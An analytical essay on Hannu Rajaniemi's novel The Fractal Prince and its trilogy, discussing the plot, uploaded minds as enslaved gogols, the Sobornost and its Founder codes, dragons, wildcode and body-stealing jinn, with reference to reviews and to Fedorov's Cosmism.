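# Hannu Rajaniemi's The Fractal Prince: Uploaded Minds, Gogols and the Sobornost

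## The novel, its plot and its world

*The Fractal Prince* is a science fiction novel by the Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi, and the second book in a trilogy about the thief Jean le Flambeur. Gollancz published it in Britain in September 2012, and Tor's American edition followed that autumn. It is set in a far-future solar system where people can copy a human mind from its brain and run the copy as software, and whoever holds a copy can mostly do as they like with it. The main plot is a heist to steal a person's mind.

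Rajaniemi, born in Ylivieska in 1978, earned a doctorate in mathematical physics at the University of Edinburgh. He was the founding director of the mathematics consultancy ThinkTank Maths, and in 2013 he co-founded the biotechnology company Helix Nano. He sold all three novels in the series to Gollancz in 2008 on the strength of twenty-four double-spaced pages. *The Quantum Thief* came out in 2010 and *The Causal Angel* closed the series in 2014. Gwern.net's *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* quotes a 2010 interview in which he already had a theme for each book: the first is about identity and memory, the second about how we construct stories of ourselves, and the third about games as a way of becoming someone else.

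### Uploading, and who lives where

An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run as software. Lewyland's *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* (2015), a fan's close reading of all three books, sets out how the early uploads in Rajaniemi's world were made. Technicians infect the brain with a virus that makes its neurons respond to light, send in light through optical fibres more or less at random, and record how the neurons fire. Nobody has to understand what any of the signals mean. Meanwhile, the technicians adjust a black-box mathematical function until its outputs match the brain's closely enough for the function to serve as the upload.

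The first half of that is real laboratory practice. As Lewyland points out, researchers have controlled and observed mouse neurons with light. The second half is an assumption the trilogy depends on, that a function that responds as a person's brain does also has that person's memories and feelings, and so is a person. If uploads can be copied as easily as files, the trilogy must also assume that nothing essential to a person is at the quantum level, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly (the no-cloning theorem).

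Much of daily life follows from this. In the opening chapter of the sequel, published in advance as Rajaniemi's *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (2014), the thief slows his clock speed so that a conversation with Mars, several light-minutes away, feels like ordinary talk. Earlier in the chapter, he considers rolling a child's mind back a few days so that the boy forgets an awkward question. Uploads live in "virs", virtual places that can be as small as a bar or as large as a world, or they take on bodies. *Gogol* is the trilogy's word for an uploaded mind, especially one that somebody copies, owns and puts to work.

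The Sobornost, a collective of uploaded minds that dominates the inner solar system, owns more gogols than anyone else. It runs on computers the size of planets. Its seven rulers, the Founders, began as human beings in the early years of uploading and have since copied themselves into clans. They say they are working to abolish death, a project they call the Great Common Task.

Their rivals are the zoku (Japanese for "clan" or "tribe"), who descend from guilds of online role-players and still treat most of life as a game. Each member carries jewels that hold entangled quantum particles, whose measured results stay correlated however far apart they are. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, members can ask the group's collective will, or "volition", for things in proportion to their entanglement, and they owe the group service in the same proportion. Elders can therefore ask for a great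 deal but refuse almost nothing, while a newcomer who refuses a request loses only a little entanglement.

The *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* argues convincingly that the zoku use the entanglement in their jewels to coordinate, which requires no signal. Readers who took the jewels for faster-than-light radios, which would be bad physics, misread the books. Two players can agree beforehand that one will follow the "heads" plan and the other the "tails" plan, according to what their particles show. In certain games, two players who share entangled particles can do better without communicating than any two players who don't share them.

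The quarrel between the two powers is fundamentally about copying. A zoku member alone holds states that nobody can duplicate, while the Sobornost will use only what it can copy and keep for ever. Sobornost minds call the zoku "quantum filth"; the zoku call anyone devoted to a cause a "meme zombie". They have already fought the Protocol War, which the zoku lost, and refugees from the zoku colony at Jupiter settled on Mars. The contrast is not absolute, because the zoku also keep back-ups, as Lewyland notes, and restore them when a member dies. In *The Quantum Thief* a young detective has the uneasy feeling that his zoku girlfriend came back slightly different from one of her deaths.

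Small family groups live far from both, inside hollowed-out ice in the Oort cloud of comets at the edge of the solar system, and make their ships by singing. They descend from Finns and have Finnish words for names. The warrior Mieli is "mind", her ship Perhonen is "butterfly", and her lost lover Sydän is "heart". Mieli considers her uniqueness part of her honour, so letting anyone copy her is a serious sacrifice.

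Sirr is the last human city on Earth. It used to orbit the planet and fell during the Collapse, the catastrophe that ended the old Earth. The desert around it is full of wildcode, rogue software and nanotechnology that attacks bodies and machines, and the people of Sirr cross it by steam train because anything more delicate breaks down. The wildcode also keeps the Sobornost away. According to Karan Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince*, the Sobornost once tried to upload every mind on Earth and failed because of the desert. Under the treaty that followed, the Cry of Wrath Accords, it must get its gogols through the mutalibun, hunters from Sirr who catch old minds in the sand.

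### The plot

At the start of *The Quantum Thief*, the thief Jean le Flambeur is in the Dilemma Prison. The inmates, many of them copies of him, play endless rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the prison, betrayal means shooting the man in the next cell. Mieli, a warrior, breaks one le Flambeur out on the orders of a patron whom she serves as her goddess. On Mars he recovers a few of his memories and a locked box. *The Fractal Prince* opens with le Flambeur and Mieli travelling to Earth on her ship.

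The patron sometimes speaks through Mieli's body. The thief works out that she is Joséphine Pellegrini, one of the Founders, and gets her to tell him how he ended up in prison. She wants him to finish the job that put him there, robbing the mind of Matjek Chen, the most powerful Founder. Chen has the Kaminari jewel, a relic that might let its user rewrite physical law and so end death, but it will not open for him. Goldschlager (2012) explains in *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* that only the pure of heart can use it, so Chen needs a copy of himself from early childhood, which is now buried in Earth's desert. Other Founders want the copy as a hold over Chen. The thief wants to use the child's mind as a mask so that he can get close enough to Chen to rob him.

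After a Sobornost Hunter nearly destroys the ship, the thief hurries to open the box. He breaks into it using a zoku router, a piece of the zoku's communications network floating in space. Inside he finds another Founder, the warlord Sumanguru, whom Chen betrayed. The thief offers him revenge, but Sumanguru blames the thief for leaving him there and refuses. The thief then traps him and takes his Founder code, the memory a copy uses to prove that it is the real thing.

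The other half of the book follows Tawaddud Gomelez, the disgraced daughter of a ruling family in Sirr. She ran away from her husband and took up with the Axolotl, the first of the body thieves and a jinn, one of the bodiless minds of the desert. Her father, Cassar, wants the city's Council to amend the Accords so that Sobornost machines can harvest gogols directly from the desert. When a councilwoman, Alile Soarez, dies, his majority is in danger, and he tells Tawaddud to charm Abu Nuwas, a rich gogol merchant whose support he now needs. She also investigates the death with a Sobornost envoy, a copy of Sumanguru, while rebel jinni attack the trains in protest at the new treaty. The inquiry takes her back to the Palace of Dreams, which she had left in trouble, and from there to the Axolotl.

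The envoy is the thief, wearing the face he took from the box. Rajaniemi writes le Flambeur's chapters in the first person and everyone else's in the third, and he keeps the envoy in the third person until, partway through, "he" becomes "I". Tori Truslow, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, describes a shift of this kind as an excellent surprise and is careful not to say whose secret it reveals. The surprise depends on the order of the chapters. Goldschlager observes that half of the narrative happens later than the other half. Nothing marks the gap at first, so one chapter shows the thief struggling with the box and the next shows him in Sirr as the envoy, after the box has been opened.

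Mieli is also on Earth, in a company of mercenaries she will betray. She finds the child and wakes him. Chen would rather lose the planet than let anyone else have his younger self, so he releases his dragons, artificial minds that nobody can control, and they devour Earth. In the previous book, Mieli let Pellegrini copy her to save the thief, and an army of those copies dies in the final battle. Goldschlager reads this as the moment Mieli regains her honour.

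The first chapter of the sequel, in which the thief looks back on events, is the best guide to how things stand at the end. A Hunter attacked the ship Perhonen, which shot Mieli into space to save her but did not survive. Wildcode would have eaten the thief in Earth's atmosphere if the Aun, the strange powers whom the people of Sirr treat as gods, had not saved him. He went back for the boy, partly out of conscience and partly because the child's refuge was the one place Chen had forbidden the dragons to touch. Then he set off a 150-kiloton nuclear charge under a 3,000-ton shell and rode the shell off the planet. The virtual bookshop inside his tiny ship contains blue and silver books that hold the compressed minds of the people of Sirr.

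The jewel was a fake. According to TV Tropes, the thief had already stolen the real one from its owners without leaving a trace. He had also been carrying a stowaway since prison, the All-Defector, an inmate that wins its games by turning into whoever it plays against. According to Lewyland, it has taken Chen by the end of the novel and wants Pellegrini next.

### Tales within tales

In his acknowledgements Rajaniemi names *The Arabian Nights* and Jan Potocki, the Polish count who wrote *The Manuscript Found in Saragossa*. In Potocki's novel a young officer lost in the Spanish mountains meets people who tell him stories, whose characters tell stories of their own. Much of Sirr's cast comes from these two books. Dunyazad, Tawaddud's respectable sister, shares her name with Scheherazade's sister, and the Tawaddud of the *Nights* is a slave girl famous for her learning. The Gomelez family comes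 from Potocki's novel.

The nested stories also matter to the plot, because in Sirr a story is a way into another mind. Jinni steal bodies by telling tales to people who do not know what they are listening to. Truslow points out that Tawaddud does the reverse, telling jinni episodes from her own life to enter their minds and learn what she needs. So when a chapter stops for a story, the reader learns some of a character's past, and somebody in the scene may be gaining or losing control of a mind. The boy on the beach is part of this pattern. He appears in short scenes, playing by the sea or in a bookshop and wondering whether to talk to strangers, well before it is clear that he is Chen.

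The novel explains hardly anything. Niall Alexander, in Reactor's *A Quantum Conundrum* (2012), lists some of the words a reader has to pick up from context: ghuls, gogols, guberniyas, virs, athar, muhtasib, mutalibun. Some of these things have a second name. People in Sirr, for example, use "athar" for the layer of digital information over the physical world, which everyone else calls the spimescape.

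An earlier Strange Horizons column, on *The Quantum Thief*, called synopsis "more or less impossible", and published summaries of the sequel show the same difficulty. Kirkus Reviews (2012) describes the Sobornost as the collective that "rules Earth", but in that case Cassar Gomelez would not need votes to amend the Accords. The mistake is understandable, since the Sobornost rules most of the space around Earth and only the wildcode keeps it from taking the planet. The same review has the Sobornost playing a "Great Game" against the zoku, whereas Rajaniemi gives that name to the zoku's own intelligence service. It also introduces the Sobornost detective in Sirr as the person he pretends to be, perhaps to avoid a spoiler.

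Other summaries mix up the characters' identities, which are the hardest thing to keep straight in a book full of copies and disguises. A review on Jack Deighton's blog, *The Fractal Prince by Hannu Rajaniemi* (2013), puts Chen in the Schrödinger box, but the thief finds Sumanguru there. Publishers Weekly's review of the third book, *The Causal Angel*, describes the boy as the thief's old enemy "reincarnated as a child". The boy is a copy that his parents paid for when he was four, not someone who has come back from the dead. He has been on his beach while another Matjek grew up, became Chen and built the dragons.

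It is unclear which character the title refers to. Goldschlager takes the fractal prince to be Chen, which makes sense for a ruler who exists as copies of copies. But it could also be the thief, le Flambeur. One of the Aun, a Flower Prince, has gone missing, and the others claim le Flambeur as one of their own. In the sequel, the boy calls him "Prince" to get his attention.

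## Gogols and the Sobornost in the text

### How a mind becomes a gogol

SelfAwarePatterns, a blog whose author read all three novels, describes legions of gogol slaves inside "just about every piece of Sobornost technology". It uses "gogol" for both uploaded people and minds made on the human template. A gogol's pattern always comes from a person, and the trilogy shows several ways of obtaining that pattern.

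Some gogols are stolen. In *The Quantum Thief*, gogol pirates work for the Sobornost on Mars and take minds from people who never agreed to it. Xuexue, a minor character in that book, used to visit parents after natural disasters and persuade them to give up their children. The children went to the Iridescent Gateway of Heaven, a camp in the Ordos desert in northern China, where the staff trained them harshly and then uploaded them. Before the Collapse, other families bought a jannah (Arabic for "garden" or "paradise"), a virtual place that kept a copy of someone's mind as insurance. Those copies are now in Earth's desert, where hunters from Sirr dig them up to sell.

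Once the mind is a file, its owner can make as many copies as there is work for. Lewyland notes that even exact copies in the same situation diverge after a few seconds, because each sees things from a slightly different place. Sobornost engineers strip a mind down to the parts a job needs, change those parts, or splice them with parts of other minds. They also build in *xiao* (Chinese for the respect children owe their parents), so that a gogol cannot stop revering the minds above it.

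Some gogols in *The Fractal Prince* do military work. In a battle scene that Goldschlager quotes, a Sobornost commander sees through the eyes of all his "copybrothers", down to "the lowest nanomissile warhead mind". A copy of the commander guides each missile and is destroyed with it.

Other gogols live in simulations of Earth's history, where they serve as ancestors. The Hsien-ku, a pair of twins who rank among the Founders, run these simulations in a structure called the Gourd. When the hsien-kus learn a new historical fact, they erase the simulated world and start a corrected one. Seeing this, the thief thinks bitterly of their rule that "only those who really existed have the right to live."

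Even a Founder's copies can have dull jobs. Copies of Chen, for example, ride as observers on Sobornost ships, each with a caged dragon to release if things go badly.

The word "gogol" comes from Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls* (1842). Russian landowners counted their serfs as "souls" and paid tax on every one listed at the last census, including those who had died since. Gogol's hero, Chichikov, travels the provinces buying these dead serfs cheaply, because they are still property on paper and he can borrow money against them. The Strange Horizons column on the first book says the allusion is "presumably" to this novel, while Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (37)*, states it as a fact. Glenn is right to be confident, because according to Gill's glossary, a character in *The Quantum Thief* describes a gogol as "a dead soul", an uploaded human mind "enslaved to carry out tasks". Rajaniemi's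 version of the joke is grimmer, since Chichikov can only trade the names of the dead, while the Sobornost forces them to work.

### Mieli's bargain

Near the end of *The Quantum Thief*, Pellegrini is ready to abandon le Flambeur and the Martian city he is in. Mieli gets permission to save them in exchange for letting Pellegrini copy her as gogols. By then Mieli has served the Sobornost for years in the hope of getting her lover Sydän back, and her uniqueness is one of the few things she has left to give.

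It is hard to say what she has consented to. She can give up her own claim to be unique, but nobody can ask the copies who will do the fighting, because they don't exist yet.

The best argument that her consent binds her copies is that each one will wake up remembering that she gave it. The copy will remember that the thief was in danger and why she thought he was worth the sacrifice, and would probably make the same choice again. We hold people to promises they made when they were younger, and that seems fair in large part because they remember making them.

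I don't think that helps Pellegrini much, though. A soldier who enlists is the same person who goes to war. After Mieli is copied, one Mieli stays aboard her ship and another goes to the front, and the one at the front gets nothing extra from the bargain. The bargain also seems to set no limit on how many copies Pellegrini makes or what she does to them. If she edits a copy until it no longer cares about the thief, that copy still owes the debt but has lost the reason for taking it on. Mieli's consent covers, at most, the copying and the service of any copy who still agrees once she is awake.

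Pellegrini answers that there is no second person to ask. She tells Mieli that all the versions are her and that she should accept it. As Lewyland points out, Pellegrini doesn't live by this. She was the last of the original Founders to leave Earth, clinging to a body crippled by age, and even her copies avoid dying when they can.

Goldschlager's view that Mieli regains her honour when the copies die depends on whether the copies are Mieli herself. If they are, she has given her life many times over and the honour is hers, but otherwise she has recovered it by sending other people to die. The reading works best if the copies go willingly, as she would have.

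The third book makes the bargain look worse. It strongly implies that Pellegrini created Sydän to lure Mieli into her service, which would mean Mieli was deceived about why she was there. It also reveals that an earlier le Flambeur had himself sent to the Dilemma Prison, hoping that countless rounds of the game would breed a kinder version of him. He made that choice for a vast number of copies who suffered for it, and the one we follow starts out with no memory of it.

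### Founders, clans and codes

The seven Founders are Chen, Pellegrini, the warlord Sumanguru, Vasilev, Chitragupta, the Hsien-ku twins (if counted as one) and the Engineer-of-Souls, who designs new kinds of mind. Each rules a planet-sized computer called a *guberniya*. Rajaniemi took the word from the provinces of the Russian Empire and named the smaller Sobornost craft after smaller districts (*oblast*, *raion*).

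Each clan has a Prime at the top, the original version of its Founder. Generations of copies rank below the Prime, and the earlier ones command more *xiao*. Goldschlager notes that copies hold more or fewer of the Founder's key memories depending on their intended work. The gogols of everybody else are at the bottom; they belong to the clans and keep the Sobornost's machinery going.

Goldschlager calls the clans "hiveminds" and finds the Founders comfortable with that. I think the term makes the clans sound more united than they are. Lewyland points out that versions of one Founder can be on opposite sides of a war and kill each other. The Founders also fight one another, and Laz (2013), in a reader's review of *The Fractal Prince*, thinks the conflict between Pellegrini and Chen sets the whole plot in motion.

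This hierarchy depends on being able to tell who is who. If a mind arrives at a Sobornost ship with Chen's face and voice and gives an order, the crew can't go by its looks, which anyone can copy. The *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* finds none of the usual safeguards sufficient, because people can copy cryptographic keys, steal quantum keys, extract passwords from a memory and crack trusted hardware.

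The Sobornost relies instead on Founder codes. Each is a memory so central to a Founder that it determines what he or she wants. Sumanguru's is of blood, fire, electricity and screaming children. Pellegrini's is her last thought as she was uploaded, a wish that le Flambeur would come back to her. Copies that have branched too many times lose both the code and the authority it gives them.

The codes are memories, and a memory is data just as a password is, so it isn't obvious why they should be safer. The *Review* argues that the codes work by changing the mind that holds them, so that a mind with Chen's defining memory wants what Chen wants and Chen can trust it whatever its history. That would explain why the Founders rely on the codes. But the plot depends on the codes failing, because the thief takes Sumanguru's code and passes as him in Sirr without wanting anything Sumanguru wants.

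Lewyland also asks why the hsien-kus don't extract everyone's defining memories from their detailed simulation of Earth's past, in which the other Founders once lived. The hsien-kus assure the disguised thief that their simulations stop short of the quantum level, so the people in them can't be perfect copies. But as Lewyland says, a good enough model of a person's life ought to be nearly as useful.

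The boy on the beach shows that a Founder code depends on a defining memory, not on descent. He is Matjek Chen, copied at the age of four, and nobody has a better claim by descent to be a chen, but he has no Founder code. Readers disagree about what Chen's defining memory is. The *Review* says it is of seeing his father's assassination on a live stream. Lewyland suggests it may be of the day Chen learned what death was, from recordings of strangers dying. Either way, the experience that made Chen who he is came after the boy was copied, so nobody could get Chen's codes from him.

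Chen wants him for that reason, since no copy made after Chen became a Founder is innocent enough for the Kaminari jewel. The Sobornost holds that earlier copies deserve more reverence, so this small boy should outrank nearly everyone in it, but Chen means to use him as a key. The opening of the third novel, which Reactor published, shows how different the two have become. The boy is in the thief's care, and the thief is teaching him that it is rude to take other people's toys without asking.

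### The Great Common Task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and former schoolteacher, began working out his ideas in the 1860s. He thought humanity had one common task, to bring everyone who had ever died back to life by scientific means. He published almost nothing while he lived, and his followers printed fewer than five hundred copies of the first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, marked "Not For Sale". *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, a scholarly essay, describes him as the founder of the movement now known as Russian Cosmism, who refused to accept death as humanity's natural destiny. "Sobornost" is a Russian word that nineteenth-century Slavophile thinkers used for a spiritual community of people living together, in contrast to Western individualism.

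Laz reads the Great Common Task as an attempt to end death, with uploading as the means. This is better than the common reading, roughly shared by Glenn and Gill, that the Task is to upload everyone. It also explains why Chen needs the jewel, since uploading everyone alive would not help people who are already dead or change the laws of physics.

The Sobornost sees one of those laws, the no-cloning theorem, as death in its purest form. Under the theorem, nothing can copy an unknown quantum state. To prove it, suppose a machine turns the state 0 into 00 and the state 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a blend of the two, *a*·0 + *b*·1. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of the blend separately, and the result is *a*·00 + *b*·11. But two real copies of the blend would be (*a*·0 + *b*·1)(*a*·0 + *b*·1), which multiplies out to *a*²·00 + *ab*·01 + *ab*·10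 + *b*²·11. The two results match only if *a* or *b* is zero, in which case there was no blend. Someone who already knows *a* and *b* can prepare the state again, but measuring an unknown state to find them disturbs it.

The Sobornost can't back up anything in a quantum state that nobody knows. They have sworn that nothing will ever be lost again, so they find this intolerable and refuse to build with such states. They slightly overstate the risk. Engineers can protect an unknown state from damage by spreading it over many particles, without copying it, so in principle it can last a very long time. But if it is destroyed, there is no copy to restore.

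In Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias* (2014), Rajaniemi says he came to the theorem by wondering what a gentleman thief could steal in a society that has plenty of everything. He settled on quantum information, which stays scarce because it can't be copied. The zoku came out of the same thought. Being impossible to copy makes a thing worth stealing in these books, and it is also why the Sobornost want nothing to do with it.

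The moral case for the Task is serious. If every death destroys a person for ever, ending death matters more than almost anything else, and it's hard to see why the people who died before we learned how to save them should count for less. Chen feels this more strongly than anyone. The early Fedorovists acted on it decently. They were a movement to free enslaved uploads, and Sumanguru, who escaped from an upload camp at eleven, fought alongside Chen to destroy the uploading operations in Africa.

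Then the liberators became the largest owners of minds in the solar system. One argument can justify nearly all of this. If everyone will eventually live again, a gogol worked to exhaustion or deleted today has only had its life interrupted. Lewyland follows the argument that far and calls it "a sickeningly slippery slope". I agree, and even complete success wouldn't answer the objection. Bringing people back restores their lives, but it doesn't undo their suffering, which they never agreed to. Chen is prepared to sacrifice "every conscious mind in the System" for the plan. The hsien-kus don't even promise to bring everyone back. They want to save only people who really existed, which excludes the minds they erase from the Gourd.

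Not all the Founders believe in the Task. In *The Fractal Prince*, Pellegrini laughs at Chen and tells him he has become a slave to "our own convenient fictions".

Rajaniemi's own view of the Sobornost is less clear. SciFiNow's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, an interview given while he was writing the second novel, calls it "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective". That description fits a state that works millions to death for a future paradise, but the magazine doesn't put the words in quotation marks, so they may be the interviewer's rather than his.

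His route to Fedorov is better documented. He told Gwern, who wrote the *Review* pseudonymously, that he had learned of Cosmism from blog posts in the mid-2000s, including one by Nader Elhefnawy that cited an essay by the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. He later read John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). He also remembers discussing Cosmism with the novelist Charles Stross, whom he knew from a writers' group in Edinburgh.

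Stross has argued that Western transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, descends from Cosmism, but Gwern disagrees. Hardly anyone in the West could have read Fedorov at the time, since his major work did not appear in English until 1990. There is also no trace of him in the writers who did shape the movement, such as Robert Ettinger, who invented cryonics, or the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Gwern thinks Stross has shown only that Cosmism came before a similar set of ideas. Gwern's case is stronger, at least until somebody finds an early transhumanist who had read Fedorov. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth* also supports it, treating Fedorov as a minor and fairly recent addition to the family tree of techno-futurism. According to Gwern, Rajaniemi doesn't endorse Stross's theory, and used Cosmism because it was unfamiliar, so that readers wouldn't immediately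 recognise the Sobornost's morality as Silicon Valley's.

### Dragons

The Sobornost once tried to make something better than a human mind and created the dragons, which are extremely capable but have no consciousness or sense of self. Gill describes the experiment as a failure and says the Sobornost had to confine the dragons to sealed virtual worlds. Lewyland adds that they lack *eudaimonia*, Greek for a flourishing life. The dragons grow and consume whatever is in their way.

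According to the *Review*, all the factions have since agreed to ban anything that could turn into a dragon and to build only with human-like minds or ordinary software. The ban covers more than conventional artificial intelligence. In *The Fractal Prince*, Pellegrini wishes she could share another person's mind completely, then reflects, "that way lie Dragons".

The ban also helps explain the gogols. According to TV Tropes, the Sobornost gave up on minds that don't follow the human pattern, so it runs its systems on spliced copies of people. A missile needs something intelligent to steer it, and an intelligence that isn't a person might become a dragon. I don't think this excuses the Founders. The ban allows them to use ordinary software for simple jobs, and it doesn't require them to own the minds they use for the others.

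They also kept their dragons. The *Review* compares these to nuclear weapons, too dangerous for anything but a last resort, and suggests that the work of containing them is one reason the Sobornost hasn't conquered the whole solar system. Chen releases them on Earth as a last resort. Lewyland raises the question of how anybody could get them back into their cages afterwards, which the books never really explain.

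According to SelfAwarePatterns, Rajaniemi has said in an interview that dragons are not necessarily what he expects from real artificial intelligence, and that they were a useful device for keeping the story among human-like characters. SelfAwarePatterns doesn't identify the interview, but it could be *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy* (Danaylov, 2014). That interview runs for over ninety minutes, and its listed topics include Rajaniemi's views on transhumanism and the singularity, but not dragons.

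The remark is believable even at second hand, because other readers have reached the same conclusion from the books. Lewyland says that dragons keep the events small enough to write about. The *Review* compares them with the work of Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later invented regions of space where such minds can't exist, whereas in Rajaniemi's books they can exist but everyone is afraid to build them.

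## Wildcode, jinn and body thieves in the text

The wildcode that kept the Sobornost off Earth had been loose in the sand and air since the Collapse. Gill's glossary defines it as "mindless unbound tech". The first two books leave the cause of the Collapse open. Laz is nearly right to blame the Sobornost for devastating Earth, since the third book, according to TV Tropes, reveals that le Flambeur and Pellegrini were responsible.

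Wildcode rebuilds the bodies it enters. Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, describes a girl whose breasts have become silk-producing spinnerets, people with limbs like a sea anemone's, and skin that turns into jewelled Penrose tiling, a pattern that never repeats. Reimer compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria pass genes directly to their neighbours as well as to their offspring. In the desert, the exchange apparently includes machines as well as living things.

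People in Sirr fly on carpets, even though wildcode in the desert corrupts delicate machines. Truslow, in Strange Horizons, describes the carpets as sheets of "expensive utility fog uncorrupted by wildcode". Utility fog is a swarm of tiny robots, or foglets, that link together into solid objects. Wildcode also threatens Sobornost bodies. Kirkus Reviews describes the envoy Sumanguru as vulnerable to it "like all his kind". The envoy is really le Flambeur, but he is vulnerable too because he has had a Sobornost-made body since his escape from prison.

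Before the Collapse, people filled Earth's air, rock and water with foglets built to take commands, and some of them still respond. Sand can therefore react to a person without understanding anything, as a voice-controlled lamp does. This can make wildcode look as though it has intentions. A passage of the novel that Alexander quotes in Reactor mentions "sand that listens to you", and Reimer imagines the desert coming alive in gusts of sentience. If something in the desert does want something, it is probably one of the minds that live there.

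### The Seals

The people of Sirr survive by using those old commands. Reimer quotes the novel on the secret Names of the Aun: "by calling them you control the world". The Names give access to functions built into the foglets. Seal makers use them to create armour against wildcode, and a Seal seems to protect its wearer through this access rather than by physically blocking the wildcode.

Cassar Gomelez tells the story of how his family learned the Names. The Aun once lived only in people's heads, as ghosts and shadows that passed painfully from one host to the next. They promised immortality so that people would keep remembering them. When technology began to offer real immortality, they risked dying out, until someone (Chen, according to Gill's glossary) set them free. TV Tropes leaves open whether the Aun are ancient gods or a lonely child genius's imaginary friends, which the Collapse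 made into something greater.

When Sirr fell from orbit, the Aun appeared to Cassar's grandfather Zoto and asked whether he and his people would like to become stories. Zoto had a wife and children, so he asked for protection instead. The Aun taught him to make Seals. In return, the people of Sirr worship the Aun and let them see the world through human eyes.

The Gomelez family apparently still makes the Seals, which gives it much control over who can survive outside the city. The Sobornost could destroy the desert, as Chen's dragons eventually do, but it would lose the minds in the sand that it wants. According to TV Tropes, the hsien-kus are building a system to take the whole Earth apart, molecule by molecule, and upload it exactly. In the meantime, the Sobornost has to buy minds from people who can walk into the desert and come back.

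### Minds for sale

Jinni are also uploads, so they are gogols by another name. Some began as insurance copies in a jannah, and others were forcibly uploaded, according to TV Tropes. One of the jinni, Zaybak, remembers being a man who took a train that smelled of people, fast food and coffee. After the Collapse he had to learn to live without a body, and he made himself a dream-train to ride in.

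People in Sirr bind jinn into jars, which are small computers, and use the jinn as servants. Abu Nuwas, the gogol merchant, has jinn bodyguards. In *The Arabian Nights*, people trap jinn in bottles and lamps. Rajaniemi told Stephen Jewell in *Author Interview*, for SFX magazine, that the Schrödinger box in the thief's half of the book appealed to him as another container for a dangerous creature "that you release at your peril".

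The hunters who dig up minds for sale work with jinni, which are themselves uploaded minds. Each hunter is linked from childhood to a jinn called a *qarin*, after the spirit companion of Islamic tradition, and the link lets the hunter see the jannahs buried in the desert. Merchants sell the captured minds to the Sobornost. By TV Tropes' account, Sirr in effect exports minds in return for scraps of Sobornost technology, although the site calls minds Sirr's currency.

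Rajaniemi compared Sirr to old Baghdad and Cairo, which stood on the ruins of earlier civilisations. He told Jewell that grave-robbing was a proper profession there, with manuals on how to avoid the traps in the pyramids. The comparison suits the hunters' skills but makes their trade look better than it is, because they take the dead themselves rather than their gold, and these dead can wake up and suffer.

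Sirr must know that jinni are people, because one of them, Mr Sen, sits on its Council. The city's best defence is that the Sobornost has already tried to take every mind on Earth, and that selling it a few is better than losing them all. This argument has some merit, but nobody asked the minds being sold. It also doesn't account for the servants in the jars, whom Sirr keeps for its own convenience.

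The Cry of Wrath Accords slow the trade because every mind has to pass through a hunter's hands. Under Cassar's amendment, the Sobornost's own machines would do the digging, presumably protected by Seals. The rebel jinni, a guerrilla movement called the *masrurs*, have reason to object, because the machines would be coming for minds like theirs. It is less clear why a gogol merchant like Abu Nuwas would vote to cut out the middleman, but he wants the chance to court Tawaddud in return for his vote.

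### How to steal a body

Zaybak was on his dream-train when he met the Flower Prince, one of the Aun, who offered to tell him the secret of stealing a human body. He accepted and became the Axolotl.

A body thief begins with a story that is hard to stop listening to. In another passage that Alexander quotes, the forbidden stories are "addictive", full of cliffhangers and "characters that insert themselves into your head and become you". To follow any story, a listener has to imagine what a character wants, fears and will do next. Here the jinn enters through the character, because by imagining the character the listener builds a working model of the jinn's mind.

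Reimer describes the next step as a kind of decompression. The story sets off a pattern of firing in the brain that feeds back into itself, and each round builds more of the new mind out of the listener's neurons. Eventually the new mind runs the body, and people in Sirr call the result a *ghul*.

Tawaddud had reason to know about ghuls. Her father, Cassar, married her off very young to Veyraz, a much older hunter whose first wife had become possessed and gone to live in the City of the Dead. Tawaddud left him and went there too. While she was away from her family, Kafur, whom she later finds again at the Palace of Dreams, taught her to entwine with jinni, joining her mind to theirs without giving up her body. She became the lover of the Axolotl, who caused a wave of body thefts and debauchery in Sirr that she remembers as the night of the ghuls. Her father calls her a "lover of monsters".

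Tawaddud was close to the most notorious body thief in the city and is still herself. A person can therefore let a jinn in without losing herself, and possession must take more than contact. Reimer adds that when minds entwine, it becomes hard to know whether a feeling is one's own or comes from a stronger will, so Tawaddud could have been changed without being replaced.

It is less clear what happens to the thief. If the story rebuilds the jinn's mind inside the listener, the original could still be in the desert without a body, while a copy has the listener's. The Axolotl's name may come from Julio Cortázar's story "Axolotl" (1956), about a man who stares at one of these salamanders in an aquarium until he finds himself looking out through the glass, while the man outside walks away and carries on with his life. In the third novel, according to TV Tropes, le Flambeur uses the Axolotl's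 body-stealing story himself, so the method doesn't depend on the jinn who first used it.

### Hofstadter's strange loop

Rajaniemi took the idea from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). He names Hofstadter in the novel's acknowledgements. Hofstadter thinks a self is a "strange loop", a feedback loop that crosses between levels.

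His model for this is a proof that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel gave every logical symbol a code number, so that a formula about numbers could itself become a number. Suppose the code for "0" is 1 and the code for "=" is 2. Gödel's method uses these codes as exponents on successive prime numbers, so "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. Facts about the formula are therefore also facts about the number. For example, 90 is divisible by 2 but not by 4, which shows that the formula begins with "0". Gödel used this method to write a formula about numbers that also means, in effect, "this formula has no proof", so that arithmetic, the lower level, described the system it belonged to.

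Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop*, a review of the later book, explains how Hofstadter applies this to the brain. The lower level is the brain's microstructure. The upper level consists of symbols, patterns of activity that represent things in the world in a simplified, "coarse-grained" way. One symbol represents the person whose brain it is. According to Closer to Truth's *Hofstadter's Strange Loops*, he calls this "I" our most central and complex symbol. A person acts, notices what she has done, adjusts her idea of who she is, and then acts on the new idea.

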